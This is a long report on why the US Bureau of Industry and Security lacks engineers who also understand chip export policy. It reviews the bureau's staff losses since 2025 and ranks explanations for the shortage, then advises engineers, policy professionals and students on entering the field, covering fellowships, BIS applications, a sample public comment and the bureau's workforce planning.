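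Many people who have both hardware and policy skills must therefore have acquired the combination at BIS. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that the bureau historically prized technical expertise and that many of its officials stayed for decades. So the number of posts at BIS and how long people stay in them affect how many of these specialists there are anywhere.

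An engineer who moves into policy may also find it hard to go back. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, so someone who spends two years on regulations returns with outdated knowledge. Managers who promote engineers for completing chips have no obvious way to credit that policy work.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Time at BIS helps people in some professions, since both Borman and Dunlap went on to jobs at Akin, but it is unknown whether a chip design team would value it as much. Some engineers may also be reluctant for a simpler reason. Many chose their profession because they like to build things, and 80,000 Hours warns that governance jobs can involve more talking and writing about technology than building it.

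### The departures of 2025 and 2026

BIS's staff has shrunk by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024, according to federal personnel figures cited in a Bloomberg investigation that TTNews reprinted. That implies BIS had about 530 staff before the decline, which is consistent with GAO's count of 585 funded posts, 52 of them vacant.

The bureau seems to have shrunk more than the rest of its department. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) shows that the Commerce Department's staff fell 14% during 2025, from 48,804 to 42,084. GAO's 21% figure counts everyone who left, without subtracting new hires. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the department had lost "roughly 20%" of its staff, which is about right for departures but too high for the net fall.

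Many of the losses at BIS were in offices that depend on technical knowledge.

| Part of BIS | Reported change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | Nearly a fifth of 218 employees left | LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews |
| Licensing officers in that unit | At least 15 left | Unnamed people |
| The unit's 12 most senior posts | 10 changed hands, some more than once | Bloomberg's review |
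| Technology supply-chain office | About half of roughly 85 people left | One unnamed person |
| International Policy Office | Completely vacant | Several unnamed people |

Bloomberg counted at least 13 senior officials who left BIS, retired or were forced out. Nine had worked there for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. Those who left include the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and several senior advisers and engineers.

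Only the bureau-wide total is an official figure. People don't always update their LinkedIn profiles, so Bloomberg may have missed some departures. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 40 people who left Export Administration understood chips. But losing the semiconductor director and even a few engineers would matter a great deal in a small group of specialists.

The administration's side comes mostly from an unnamed person familiar with the bureau, who told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs after President Trump took office. Commerce spokespeople declined to comment. In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is fulfilling its mission "more effectively than ever". A new government is entitled to change policy, and some officials who dislike the change will leave.

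Others describe more pressure. Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters at the law firm Gibson Dunn, write that longtime officials have left or "been encouraged to leave". Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees export controls, blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". In February 2026 the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026) published a letter asking why the department had removed senior leaders of the supply-chain office, reportedly placing one on leave.

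Government statistics don't clearly show how many people left by choice. Across the 11 agencies that GAO studied, 79% of departures in 2025 were voluntary and 18% involuntary. But "voluntary" includes people who accepted the government's offer to resign in exchange for paid leave, and some of them presumably expected to lose their jobs anyway. GAO gives no separate figures for BIS.

An engineer considering the job may care more about its terms than about why other people left. New federal employees serve a probationary period of one or two years. Since April 2025, their agency has had to certify that keeping them is in the public interest, and it can dismiss them for reasons other than poor performance. As of June 2026, they had no right to appeal a dismissal until the government finished a new rule. At the Commerce Department, 28% of probationary employees left in 2025. An engineer who gives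 up $300,000 of shares for such a job is taking a considerable risk.

The departures can't explain why specialists were already scarce in 2023. They may not even have reduced the number of people in the United States who have both skills, because those who left kept their knowledge. Companies, law firms and think tanks may have gained the expertise the government lost. Borman, for example, now works at Akin and advises CSIS. Over time, though, a bureau with fewer veterans will have fewer people to train newcomers.

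BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, according to the person familiar with the bureau. Most of the new money for that year was for enforcement, so the bureau could return to its old size with fewer people who can assess a chip. Warren asked how many of the vacated posts BIS had refilled and how many it was abolishing. A breakdown by occupation would be even more useful.

### Whether posts and authority are scarcer than people

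A rival explanation is that the government has too few jobs for specialists and gives too little authority to the specialists it has. The evidence on jobs is good up to 2024. Export Administration had almost the same number of posts in 2024 as in 2013, although licence applications grew. BIS officials told GAO that the bureau often cut its staffing requests substantially because of legal limits on spending, so it may have wanted engineers it never asked Congress to fund.

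BIS was able to hire when it had extra money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the bureau used supplemental funding from Congress to create 57 temporary posts. It later moved 56 of the temporary staff into vacant permanent posts, 30 of them in Export Administration. Those permanent posts had been empty, so money was not the only limit on hiring. GAO doesn't say how many of these people were engineers.

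Dunlap told Export Compliance Daily that he would not be surprised if an advert for enforcement agents, which BIS had not yet published, drew "thousands" of applicants. His guess is weak evidence about engineers, because applicants for agent jobs do not need to know anything about chips.

The evidence on whether staff have enough authority is weaker, because much of it comes from anonymous sources. A former Commerce official told CBS News, in a passage quoted by Political Wire, that investigators were "not empowered" to enforce the law fully. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that a rule on subsidiaries of listed companies would be hard to implement. BIS soon suspended the rule as part of the 2025 trade truce with China. A person familiar with the bureau disputed that staff had given the warning. If Bloomberg's sources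 are right, hiring more experts would not have helped, because the bureau already had people who saw the problem.

The government may also want less of this expertise than it once did. Timura and Toussaint observed in January 2026 that BIS had begun to prefer shorter and less technical rules, and expected this to continue "by choice or necessity". If BIS is choosing simpler rules, it needs fewer engineers to draft them, but it may instead be writing simple rules because it has lost the people who could draft complicated ones.

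The November remote-access rule suggests that demand continues, since someone had to define linked data centres and set a limit on total computing power. Simpler rules can also create technical work. Timura and Toussaint note that such rules may cover far more transactions, which would leave licensing officers to make distinctions missing from the rules.

### Whether a team can replace one person with both skills

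An engineer and a lawyer who work together may not need to know much about each other's subject. Employers could then choose from far more candidates, and replace either person without looking for someone who has both skills. BIS already works this way to some extent through its technical advisory committees, which recommend limits for new controls. A bipartisan Senate bill would form technical advisory committees as part of a reform of BIS licensing (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

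Committees can be slow, however. BIS invited people to join its committee on emerging technology in August 2018, but it first met in May 2020 and has since met about four times a year. Nvidia started selling a chip designed to fall under the 2022 limits within weeks of their introduction. Experts from industry may also work for companies that a rule would restrict.

Government teams also lose time when they are split across offices. Dunlap said agents in the field typically have to ask Export Administration in Washington whether a product needs a licence. Kessler told Congress he wanted to hire engineers to support enforcement, which Dunlap expected to speed up investigations. Agents would still rely on engineers as part of a team, but they would not have to wait for another unit to answer.

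The harder problem is that a lawyer and an engineer may not know what to ask each other. The lawyer could take the wrong H100 speed from a data sheet, or the engineer could leave "operation" undefined, and neither would see a reason to check with the other. Each has to understand enough of the other's work to spot such mistakes, or a third person has to spot them.

Experts told 80,000 Hours that people who can act as a "bridge", explaining the technology to policymakers and policy to engineers, are especially useful. A team of six or eight might need only one such person, so BIS might need a few dozen people with both skills instead of hundreds. That makes the shortage look more manageable, but it also means that losing any one of them would do more harm.

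### Ranking the explanations

The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The lack of posts ranks first because GAO counted posts over more than a decade. Pay ranks lower because, although the pay gap is clear, its effect on engineers' decisions is not.

| Rank | Explanation | Strength of evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few government posts | Strong up to 2024 | Qualified applicants for each new engineering post |
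| 2 | Unstable employment | Strong on departures since 2025, weaker on their effect on recruits | Exit interviews; how many posts BIS refilled |
| 3 | Pay | Moderate; strongest for AI chip designers | Reasons engineers give for refusing offers |
| 4 | Years of training in two subjects | Moderate, mostly from job adverts and careers | How long newly hired engineers take to work alone |
| 5 | Citizenship, clearance and disclosure | Clear rules, unmeasured effect | How many candidates withdraw at each step |
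| 6 | General shortage of chip engineers | Good for industry, weak for so few policy jobs | Whether applications rise when chip companies cut staff |
| 7 | Lost promotion in industry | Very weak | Careers of engineers who returned from government |

The order of these reasons could change soon. If Congress funds the 38 engineers and BIS fills the posts quickly, the main problem was probably a lack of jobs. If the posts stay empty for a year, pay and job security will look much more important.

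## How to enter the field from engineering, trade or university

Newcomers can try this work before Congress funds any new posts. BIS is taking public comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027. Anyone may submit one, and the necessary documents are free.

Four documents are worth reading first, whatever the reader's background: the control-list entry 3A090 with its technical notes, the 2023 chip rule, Part 750 of the regulations on licence applications, and GAO's 2025 audit of BIS. The 2023 rule is probably the most instructive, because in its long introduction officials respond to comments on the first rule and explain why they rejected suggestions that looked sensible. 80,000 Hours recommends Emerging Tech Policy, a free website on how Congress, agencies and think tanks work. The site belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in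 policy jobs.

### An engineer with several years in the chip industry

An engineer has already learned the slower subject, so the first months go on the rules.

1. Calculate the total processing performance and performance density of three chips from their data sheets, and find the paragraph of 3A090 that covers each. Anyone who gets about 31,700 for the H100 has used the sparse figure.
2. Ask the company's export compliance staff for a product to classify. Somebody has to do this for every new chip, and a real deadline is a good reason to finish reading a regulation.
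3. Publish one short analysis of a single provision, using only public information and with the employer's permission.
4. Send it to a researcher who has written about the same rule, and to the BIS official whom the rule names as the contact for technical questions.
5. Apply for BIS engineering posts and for the Horizon Fellowship in the same year.

The classification work matters most for a BIS application, because the bureau wants a year of experience in using engineering to analyse policies. According to USAJOBS, unpaid work counts towards that year. But the résumé must give the weekly hours of any job under 40 hours, which suggests that BIS counts part-time work in proportion. If so, an engineer who advises a think tank for five hours a week would need a long time:

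52 weeks × 40 hours = 2,080 hours

2,080 ÷ 5 = 416 weeks, or eight years

Giving unpaid advice can strengthen an application, but it can't replace a year in a job where classification or technical standards are a large part of the work.

The move takes about a year and a half. Horizon accepted applications until August 30, 2026, for jobs that start in summer 2027. If it keeps that schedule, an engineer who starts reading now and applies in August 2027 would begin work in summer 2028. A job at BIS could start sooner, depending on when the bureau advertises and how long the clearance takes.

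### A trade or policy professional without hardware training

Someone who already works with regulations needs a sense of scale more than a second degree. The best start is to do the same three calculations as the engineer, slowly, and then work out why the 2022 rule didn't cover the A800 and the 2023 rule didn't cover the H20. The next resources to use are the Emerging Technology Observatory's supply-chain explorer and Epoch AI's data on chip components, which show who makes what and where the shortages are. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) is a useful model because it sets out facts about chip supply before drawing five implications for policy. People who read only the policy half of such reports learn the vocabulary but not how to judge whether a quantity such as 700 chips is large.

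A good first publication is a two-page guide that shows a small data-centre company whose ownership to trace, which chips to count and how to add them up under the remote-access rule. An engineer should check every number before publication. The guide is then worth showing to compliance managers at cloud companies, who must apply the same rule and are sometimes hiring.

The first jobs to try are compliance roles at chip and cloud companies and export policy analyst posts at BIS. A person with real licensing experience could plausibly get one within six to twelve months, without a fellowship. Horizon also runs a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Its last deadline was July 22, 2026.

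### A student

For a student, the choice of degree comes first. Hardware jobs usually require a degree in computer engineering, according to 80,000 Hours, and an engineering degree also meets BIS's education rule. Under the rules on USAJOBS, physics and computer science students can also qualify by passing the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, a written test towards an American engineering licence, or by completing at least 60 semester hours of suitable courses in physical science, mathematics and engineering. Those courses are much easier to take during a degree than later in a career.

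A first project can be to check a published estimate. A student might take an estimate of how many AI chips a country has, compare it with public information on data centres and power connections, and explain the difference in two pages. *Janet Egan*, a page from the research-training programme MATS on the compute projects Egan supervises there, lists other suitable questions, such as where companies are building AI data centres and why. A professor can check the method, but the person who made the original estimate is a more useful reader, and authors often answer a polite email that contains a calculation.

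Congressional internships and junior fellowships are good posts for university students to apply for in their final year. Students can realistically get a first policy job within a year of graduating. Jobs that depend on hardware judgement take longer to reach, perhaps three to five years, because most students will have to spend part of that time working at a chip or cloud company.

### A comment on the remote-access rule in one month

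BIS received only 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and published its responses to them, so a careful comment from an unknown engineer has a fair chance of reaching someone who can change the rule's text.

The example here concerns the rule's limit of 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres count together towards that limit only if they are linked. Suppose that a company headquartered in China rents 94 servers, each with eight H200s, at each of four unlinked sites that belong to one operator and have no other Chinese customers:

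One site: 94 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 11.9 million (under the limit)

Four sites: 4 × 11.9 million ≈ 47.5 million (about four times the limit)

Whether this matters depends on what the customer does with the chips. Training a large model across unlinked sites is difficult, but running a finished one is easy. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An eight-chip H200 server has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory, so each server can hold its own copy and run it without the other sites.

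The work takes about 40 hours, spread over four weeks.

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| December 7–13 | Read the rule, copy out the definitions, choose one gap and check whether the law firms have already written about it |
| December 14–20 | Do the calculation for two different chips; look for reasons why BIS might have left the gap on purpose |
| December 21–27 | Draft two pages; send them to someone who runs servers and someone who works in compliance |
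| December 28–January 3 | Correct, shorten and submit through regulations.gov, the government's site for comments |

That leaves two weeks before the deadline, which the writer will probably need because at least one of the two readers will be away for Christmas.

A weak comment might read like this:

> I have been an engineer in the semiconductor industry for ten years, and I am deeply concerned that the threshold is far too high. China will exploit this loophole. BIS should lower the threshold substantially and work with industry to strengthen enforcement.

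An official can do nothing with it. It names no provision, proposes no number, and offers the writer's career in place of a calculation. Here is the core of a better one:

> The limit on "significant" computing power combines data centers only if they are linked. A company headquartered in China could rent 752 H200s at each of four unlinked sites from one operator. Each site would stay under 12 million units, but the company would have about 47.5 million in total. Unlinked sites are poor for training a large model, but they can run one well because a single eight-chip server can hold a full copy. I suggest counting all the computing power that an operator provides to the same ultimate parent company, whether or not the sites are linked. Operators could do this from billing records. This change would not cover a customer that splits its rentals among several operators. If BIS intends to leave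 the running of models outside the limit, the final rule should say so.

The last three sentences make the comment credible because they show that the writer has thought about who would do the counting and admit what the fix misses. The gap may be deliberate, and an official who knows it is can answer the question instead of dismissing the comment.

The writer can also post the same two pages on a personal website and send them to the researchers at CSIS and IAPS who have written about remote access. 80,000 Hours argues that one substantial, widely read analysis can quickly establish someone as a credible voice, even without a long CV. A comment that nobody reads on a government website won't do that, so the writer should expect to spend some time sending it to people. After January 19, the piece is still useful as an analysis of a published control.

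### More years in industry, or moving now

The main reason to stay in an engineering job longer is to gain deeper technical expertise. According to 80,000 Hours, people at the most advanced companies understand new technology best. BIS's GS-14 engineering posts require experience as a lead engineer, which few people have after three years. Staying longer also allows engineers to build savings and earn more when they move, since Horizon now has a senior level for people with about twelve years' experience.

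An engineer who delays leaving industry may never leave. The same guide warns that well-paid industry jobs can become hard to give up, and suggests saving more than usual or donating everything earned above a set amount. Demand may also fall. Researchers told the charity in 2023 that the need for hardware expertise was strong, and it has lasted more than three years since, but they were less sure it would last five.

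Nobody seems to have measured how fast knowledge of chips goes out of date, and the rate surely differs by type of knowledge. Product knowledge ages in a year or two, but an engineer can learn a new chip's figures from its data sheet in an afternoon. Knowledge of how a new production line fails, or how engineers connect thousands of chips, lasts much longer and is much harder for outsiders to get.

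Knowledge of the rules also goes out of date quickly. BIS has issued or substantially changed its chip controls five times in just over four years. An engineer who studies the regulations today but waits five years to use them will have to start again, so it makes sense to learn them shortly before using them.

Completed projects are probably a better guide to when to leave engineering than years of experience. A chip design takes up to two years, so an engineer with three or four years' experience can have seen one product through, including what went wrong. That is enough for most research jobs and for Horizon's middle level. Someone who expects to lead a project within a year has a good reason to stay, because that experience opens up GS-14 posts. Otherwise, another year of the same work adds little that a policy employer would notice.

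### Trying the work while keeping a job

The easiest way for an engineer to test whether the work suits them is to advise people who already do it, as 80,000 Hours suggests. The engineer could look for a published estimate that depends on something they know well, such as the share of working dies on a new production line, then send the author one specific correction with a public source and offer an hour's call. Three or four such exchanges will show whether the engineer likes explaining things to people who don't know the technical vocabulary.

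Many employment contracts restrict outside work, even if it is unpaid. Under US law, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country, so an adviser should stick to published facts.

Part-time programmes offer a longer trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 for part-time work on one policy idea between September 2026 and February 2027. Horizon's Career Accelerator lasts nine months and is mostly online. According to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), its optional training takes up to about five hours a week for four to six weeks, and the rest of the programme usually takes less than two hours a week. Participants can request up to $100,000 to cover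 an unpaid or badly paid policy job, a course or a move to Washington. Horizon decides these requests case by case, but the money could remove much of the financial risk for an engineer with a family. 80,000 Hours recommends a shorter option, BlueDot Impact's selective course on AI governance, which takes six days full time.

An engineer who enjoys the calls during the trial but keeps putting off the writing would probably make a better adviser than analyst. Other problems also show up early in a trial.

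| Error | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about chip policy in general | After a week, the notes contain no paragraph number | Pick one definition and test it |
| Reading commentary instead of rules | The reader can quote a think tank but can't find the threshold in the regulation | Go back to 3A090 |
| Collecting courses | A third certificate and nothing published | Set a date for two pages |
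| Relying on inside knowledge | A key figure in the draft has no public source | Remove it or find one |
| Staying in industry by default | The leaving date has moved twice, each time to the next share payout | Apply for something with a deadline |
| Waiting for one fellowship | The calendar has a single date in it | Apply to several, and to ordinary jobs |

### Fellowships and placements

Most of the 2027 application rounds have closed. Most deadlines fall between June and early November, so a reader who starts now has about six months to prepare for the next ones.

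The Horizon Fellowship suits the widest range of people. According to its terms, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows work full time in a federal agency, Congress or a think tank, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Fellows need no policy experience. Rutgers lists the right to work in the United States as a requirement, but not citizenship.

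TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, years of graduate study count as experience but internships do not, so someone with a new bachelor's degree can't apply. No security clearance is required. The early-career *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* has a stipend of $78,000 a year, but it runs from January to October, so fellows receive about $65,000. The mid-career *Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* pays $96,750.

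The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers across the federal government. The State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program* lists chips and semiconductors among the subjects fellows may work on. AAAS added placements outside government for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). The American Physical Society (APS) runs a smaller program in Congress, and Illinois Physics' *Now Open* gives this year's terms.

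Research fellowships at IAPS and GovAI are shorter than the posts at RAND. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists chip export controls among its main fields and does not expect applicants to have technical expertise. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has no strict degree requirement and is open to promising undergraduates. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) advertises a fixed-term research job, and its *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* describes a fellowship that people can do part time.

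| Programme | Who can apply | Length | Pay | Latest known deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | Usually under 3 years' work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 a year | August 30, 2026 |
| Horizon, fellow | Usually 3+ years or a PhD | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 | August 30, 2026 |
| Horizon, senior fellow | Usually 12+ years, with leadership | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more | August 30, 2026 |
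| TechCongress, early career | US citizens and DACA recipients; 2–6 years | January–October | $6,500 a month | June 25, 2026; reopens summer 2027 |
| TechCongress, mid-career | US citizens and DACA recipients; 8+ years | January–December | $96,750 | Reopens summer 2027 |
| AAAS at the State Department | US citizens with a doctorate, or an engineering master's and 3 years' work | 12 months, usually renewable | Not listed | November 1 each year |
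| APS in Congress | US citizens and APS members with a physics PhD, or a master's and 3 years' work | 12 months | $88,992 | November 4, 2025, for 2026–27 |
| IAPS | Open to many backgrounds; remote places in many countries | February 22–May 14, 2027 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | Closed |
| GovAI, Washington | Right to work in the US | January 18–April 9, 2027 | $21,000 | July 12, 2026 |
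| RAND, AI policy resident | Researchers in AI and security policy | Fixed term | $110,900–$183,300 | Not listed; posted April 2026 |
| RAND, technology and security fellow | Undergraduates to mid-career | Usually 6 months, renewable up to 3 years | Not listed | Not listed |

The three-month stipends look larger when quoted as annual rates (GovAI's is equivalent to $84,000 a year), but fellows have to find another job in the spring. At IAPS, more than half of the last group extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks, possibly because they had work to finish or had no job to go to.

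Fellows who want to work on chips should say so early, because most of these programmes cover AI policy in general. Severin Field, a former Intel engineer, joined IAPS in 2026 with an interest in export controls, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, but his published work from the fellowship was about self-improving AI, and he contributed to a report on democratic oversight. Onni Aarne, who leads compute policy at IAPS, was one of its 2026 mentors, but mentors make the final decision on whom they take.

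There is little data on what fellows do afterwards. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy work. The two programs' outcomes may be more similar than these figures suggest, because Horizon may also count policy jobs at companies.

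Both programmes report their own success, and they select people who were likely to do well anyway. Neither gives the share of participants who went into chip controls or BIS, the figure readers of these listings would most want. IAPS and GovAI name employers but publish no proportions.

### Applying for a BIS post

Job adverts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can close within a week. The bureau says its GS-14 engineer post was open from April 20 to 27, 2026. A computer engineer post was open from May 13 to 20. Candidates therefore need a saved USAJOBS search and a finished résumé before the advert appears. They should also check who may apply. FederalGovernmentJobs.us' *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) lists the May post as open to "Status Candidates", which normally means current and some former federal employees.

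BIS filled its 2026 engineering posts under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual competitive rating and ranking of applicants. Applicants must still meet every requirement, and the résumé itself must show the required experience. A line such as "classified 14 products under the export regulations and wrote the technical justification" helps more than a paragraph about yields. USAJOBS limits the résumé to two pages, which must include exact dates for each job and the applicant's citizenship. Most men must also show that they have registered for Selective Service, the military draft list.

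According to USAJOBS, BIS will reject an application that contains a photograph, a Social Security number, or personal details such as age or religion. Europeans often include a photograph and such personal details in their CVs.

Applicants submit proof of education with the application, either an unofficial transcript or a list of courses with grades, dates and credit hours. Anyone with a foreign degree needs a course-by-course evaluation from an accredited private organisation. This is impossible to arrange during a one-week application window, so they should get it before applications open.

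For several posts, applicants also take an online assessment called USA Hire. USAJOBS tells them to set aside at least three hours, and those who get the link after the advert closes have 48 hours to finish. The system usually reuses the answers for a year, so rushing the assessment for one post can spoil a later application for a better one. BIS's August advert for engineers used a structured interview instead.

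Applicants get up to four notices: that the application has arrived, whether they meet the minimum requirements, whether BIS has referred them to the hiring official, and whether they have the job. The background investigation, drug test and clearance come after a tentative offer. These can take months, so it is safer to wait for a final offer and a start date before resigning from a current job.

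New officials need to review their shares before that date, because federal law bars them from working on matters that affect their own holdings. A standing exemption covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved in a case, counting shares owned by a spouse and young children.

Officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the capital gains tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. They must already be in the job and have the certificate before they sell. An engineer who sells before starting the job loses this benefit, so it is best to call the department's ethics office between the tentative offer and the first day.

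## How employers can recruit and keep these specialists

Before hiring, a manager has to work out how many people the work needs and what skills each person must have. BIS could not show either when GAO audited it. The bureau made its last bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, but it stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after 2017. BIS officials couldn't tell the auditors whether anyone had used the plan after that, because the employees who knew about it had left.

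### Estimating the workload

Federal guidance recommends planning staffing two to three years ahead. GAO says a plan also needs a list of the team's activities, how often each occurs and how long it takes. BIS counts its applications and end-use checks, but not the hours they take. In a March 2024 document, it called for more enforcement and technical experts, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model behind its staffing numbers.

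The calculation itself is simple. The figures below are invented, for a small team of engineers who judge chip rules and cases.

| Activity | Times a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing AI chip licence applications | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Deciding whether data centres are linked | 80 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Drafting or revising a rule | 2 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Supporting an enforcement case | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
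| Checking a new chip against the limits | 40 | 20 | 800 |

After leave, training and meetings, one engineer has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for this work. If 9% of posts are usually vacant, as at BIS in 2024:

11,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 7.3 engineers

7.3 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 8 posts

If the data-centre cases take 60 hours each instead of 30, the team needs ten posts. The time per data-centre case is the least certain number in the table because the remote-access rule is new, so the manager should time the first dozen cases before asking for money. These cases alone are more than one person can handle, so a team that hires only one data-centre engineer will fall behind.

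Managers who expect sudden budget cuts need a plan more than those with stable funding. The plan should include what the team will stop doing if it loses a tenth of its money. BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget. They were right about the volatility. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from the bureau, 10.5% of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

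Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan but has not carried it out. In December 2025 the department said it did not intend to respond further, and in May 2026 it had no progress to report. GAO still lists the recommendation as an open priority, a status reserved for changes that could significantly improve how government works. But GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, singles out the census and the protection of personal data and doesn't mention BIS.

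Commerce now requires something similar. A March bulletin from the Department of Commerce (2026) describes plans in which each bureau sets out its current and future staffing, with ceilings on headcount. The ceilings limit hiring, but someone still has to work out how many people each bureau needs.

### Ways to obtain expertise

| Route | Speed | Cost | Independence from industry | Knowledge that stays |
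|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent engineers | Slow, mainly because of clearances | About $310,000 a post in BIS's budget requests | High, once they have dealt with shares and former employers | Most, if they stay |
| Direct-hire authority | Shortens selection but not clearance | No extra pay | No effect | Same as for permanent staff |
| Special pay rates | Slow to approve | Higher salaries for a whole group | May reduce the pull of industry | More, if fewer people leave |
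| Fellows and loans | Months | Home institution or a funder may pay | Depends on who pays and on the next job | Little, unless they train others |
| Contractors | Weeks to months | High per hour, but temporary | Depends on their other clients | Little, unless they hand over their methods |
| Industry advisory committees | Quick if they already meet | Low | Low | Mostly stays with the companies |

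The cost of a permanent post comes from two BIS requests for specialised engineers:

Fiscal 2026: $6 million ÷ 19 ≈ $316,000

Fiscal 2027: $11.7 million ÷ 38 ≈ $308,000

That is about twice the starting salary at GS-14. The requests presumably include benefits, equipment and other overheads, so a manager who budgets only for salaries will run out of money halfway through hiring.

BIS used direct-hire authority for its 2026 engineering posts. This authority speeds up selection, but the security clearance can still take months. The government has also restricted civilian hiring since 2025. GAO notes that agencies could get exemptions for national-security posts, and a manager hiring chip engineers has good grounds to request one.

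The government can set special pay rates for occupations in which it struggles to recruit. The Patent and Trademark Office, which like BIS is part of Commerce, has long used them for its patent examiners, many of whom are engineers. BIS's 2026 job adverts gave the ordinary Washington salary range. A special rate could improve the starting offer considerably, but federal law caps it at about $197,000, roughly a third below the pay of Nvidia's median employee. Agencies can also offer a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of salary for each year a new employee agrees to stay, for up to four years. At the bottom of GS-14, the maximum bonus is about $36,000 a year, which would replace roughly a third of the shares that the engineer in the earlier example gives up.

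Borrowing staff suits roles that need knowledge that quickly goes out of date. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff for two years, extendable to four, from universities, some national laboratories and certain nonprofits, but not from chip companies. US Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists, offers its members streamlined routes into private-sector jobs afterwards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That will attract applicants, but members should not assess the licences of a chip company they hope to join.

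A contractor can work out an office's structure and resources, including an estimate of its workload. Commerce paid one to do this for BIS's supply-chain office, the newest part of the bureau. The work did not cover licensing or enforcement, which are older and lacked such an analysis.

Advisory committees are cheap, and one helped BIS write the formula for total processing performance. But CSIS's *Management Matters*, a critique of how the bureau is run, faults BIS leaders for letting these committees "lie dormant." New committees, such as those in the Senate bill that Bennet describes, will help only if officials call meetings.

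Most teams would probably do best with a permanent core, borrowed specialists for new technology, and a committee to check facts. BIS hired temporary staff after Russia invaded Ukraine and kept nearly all of them, which is a good precedent for adding to that core.

### The target of 100 extra staff

In April, the trade press reported a hiring spree at BIS, which was working towards a target of 100 extra staff by July 2026. Matt Axelrod, a former head of enforcement at BIS, said that "more agents means more investigations", according to *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026), a notice from his current firm, Gibson Dunn.

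It is not publicly known whether BIS met the target. Kessler's prepared statement to Congress in July gave the number of enforcement positions but not how many were filled. A single total would be of little use to a manager anyway, because a bureau could reach it by hiring 100 investigators and no one who can read a chip's data sheet. It is better to set a target for each occupation and count people only once they have their clearance and started work.

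### Testing a candidate

In its August advert for engineers on USAJOBS, BIS says it will use a structured interview, in which interviewers ask systematically about past behaviour or imagined situations. The advert lists four competencies: technical competence, technical credibility, strategic thinking, and planning and evaluating. An interview can test all four, but it won't show whether the candidate can write, so employers could add a 90-minute writing exercise.

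Suppose a company wants to sell an invented chip, the K1, to China. The candidate gets the 2023 limits and a one-page data sheet. The sheet lists 560 trillion 16-bit operations per second "with sparsity", which doubles the dense figure. The package contains 500 square millimetres of advanced silicon and 400 of older, planar silicon. The company offers to reduce the chip's total processing performance to 2,900 by changing its firmware. The candidate must work out the chip's tier before and after the change, then advise a minister in no more than 150 words whether to accept the offer.

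Total processing performance: 280 × 16 = 4,480

Performance density: 4,480 ÷ 500 ≈ 9.0 (upper tier)

After the change: 2,900 ÷ 500 = 5.8 (lower tier)

A candidate who divides by all 900 square millimetres gets a density of about 5 and puts the original chip in the lower tier. One who uses the sparse figure gets 8,960 and reaches the right tier by accident, so the markers need to see the working. A good memo might read:

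> I recommend rejecting the company's offer unless it disables the extra units permanently. The original K1 is in the upper tier because its performance density is 9.0, against a limit of 5.92. Disabling the units would bring it down to 5.8, just inside the lower tier. But the company plans to disable them in firmware, which a buyer may be able to replace. Blowing fuses on the chip would remove that risk. I am sure of the calculation but not of how hard the firmware is to replace. An independent laboratory could test a sample. The company will probably object that fuses would delay the launch.

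| Criterion | Points | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 5 | Dense speed, correct area, both tiers right | Right tier from wrong figures |
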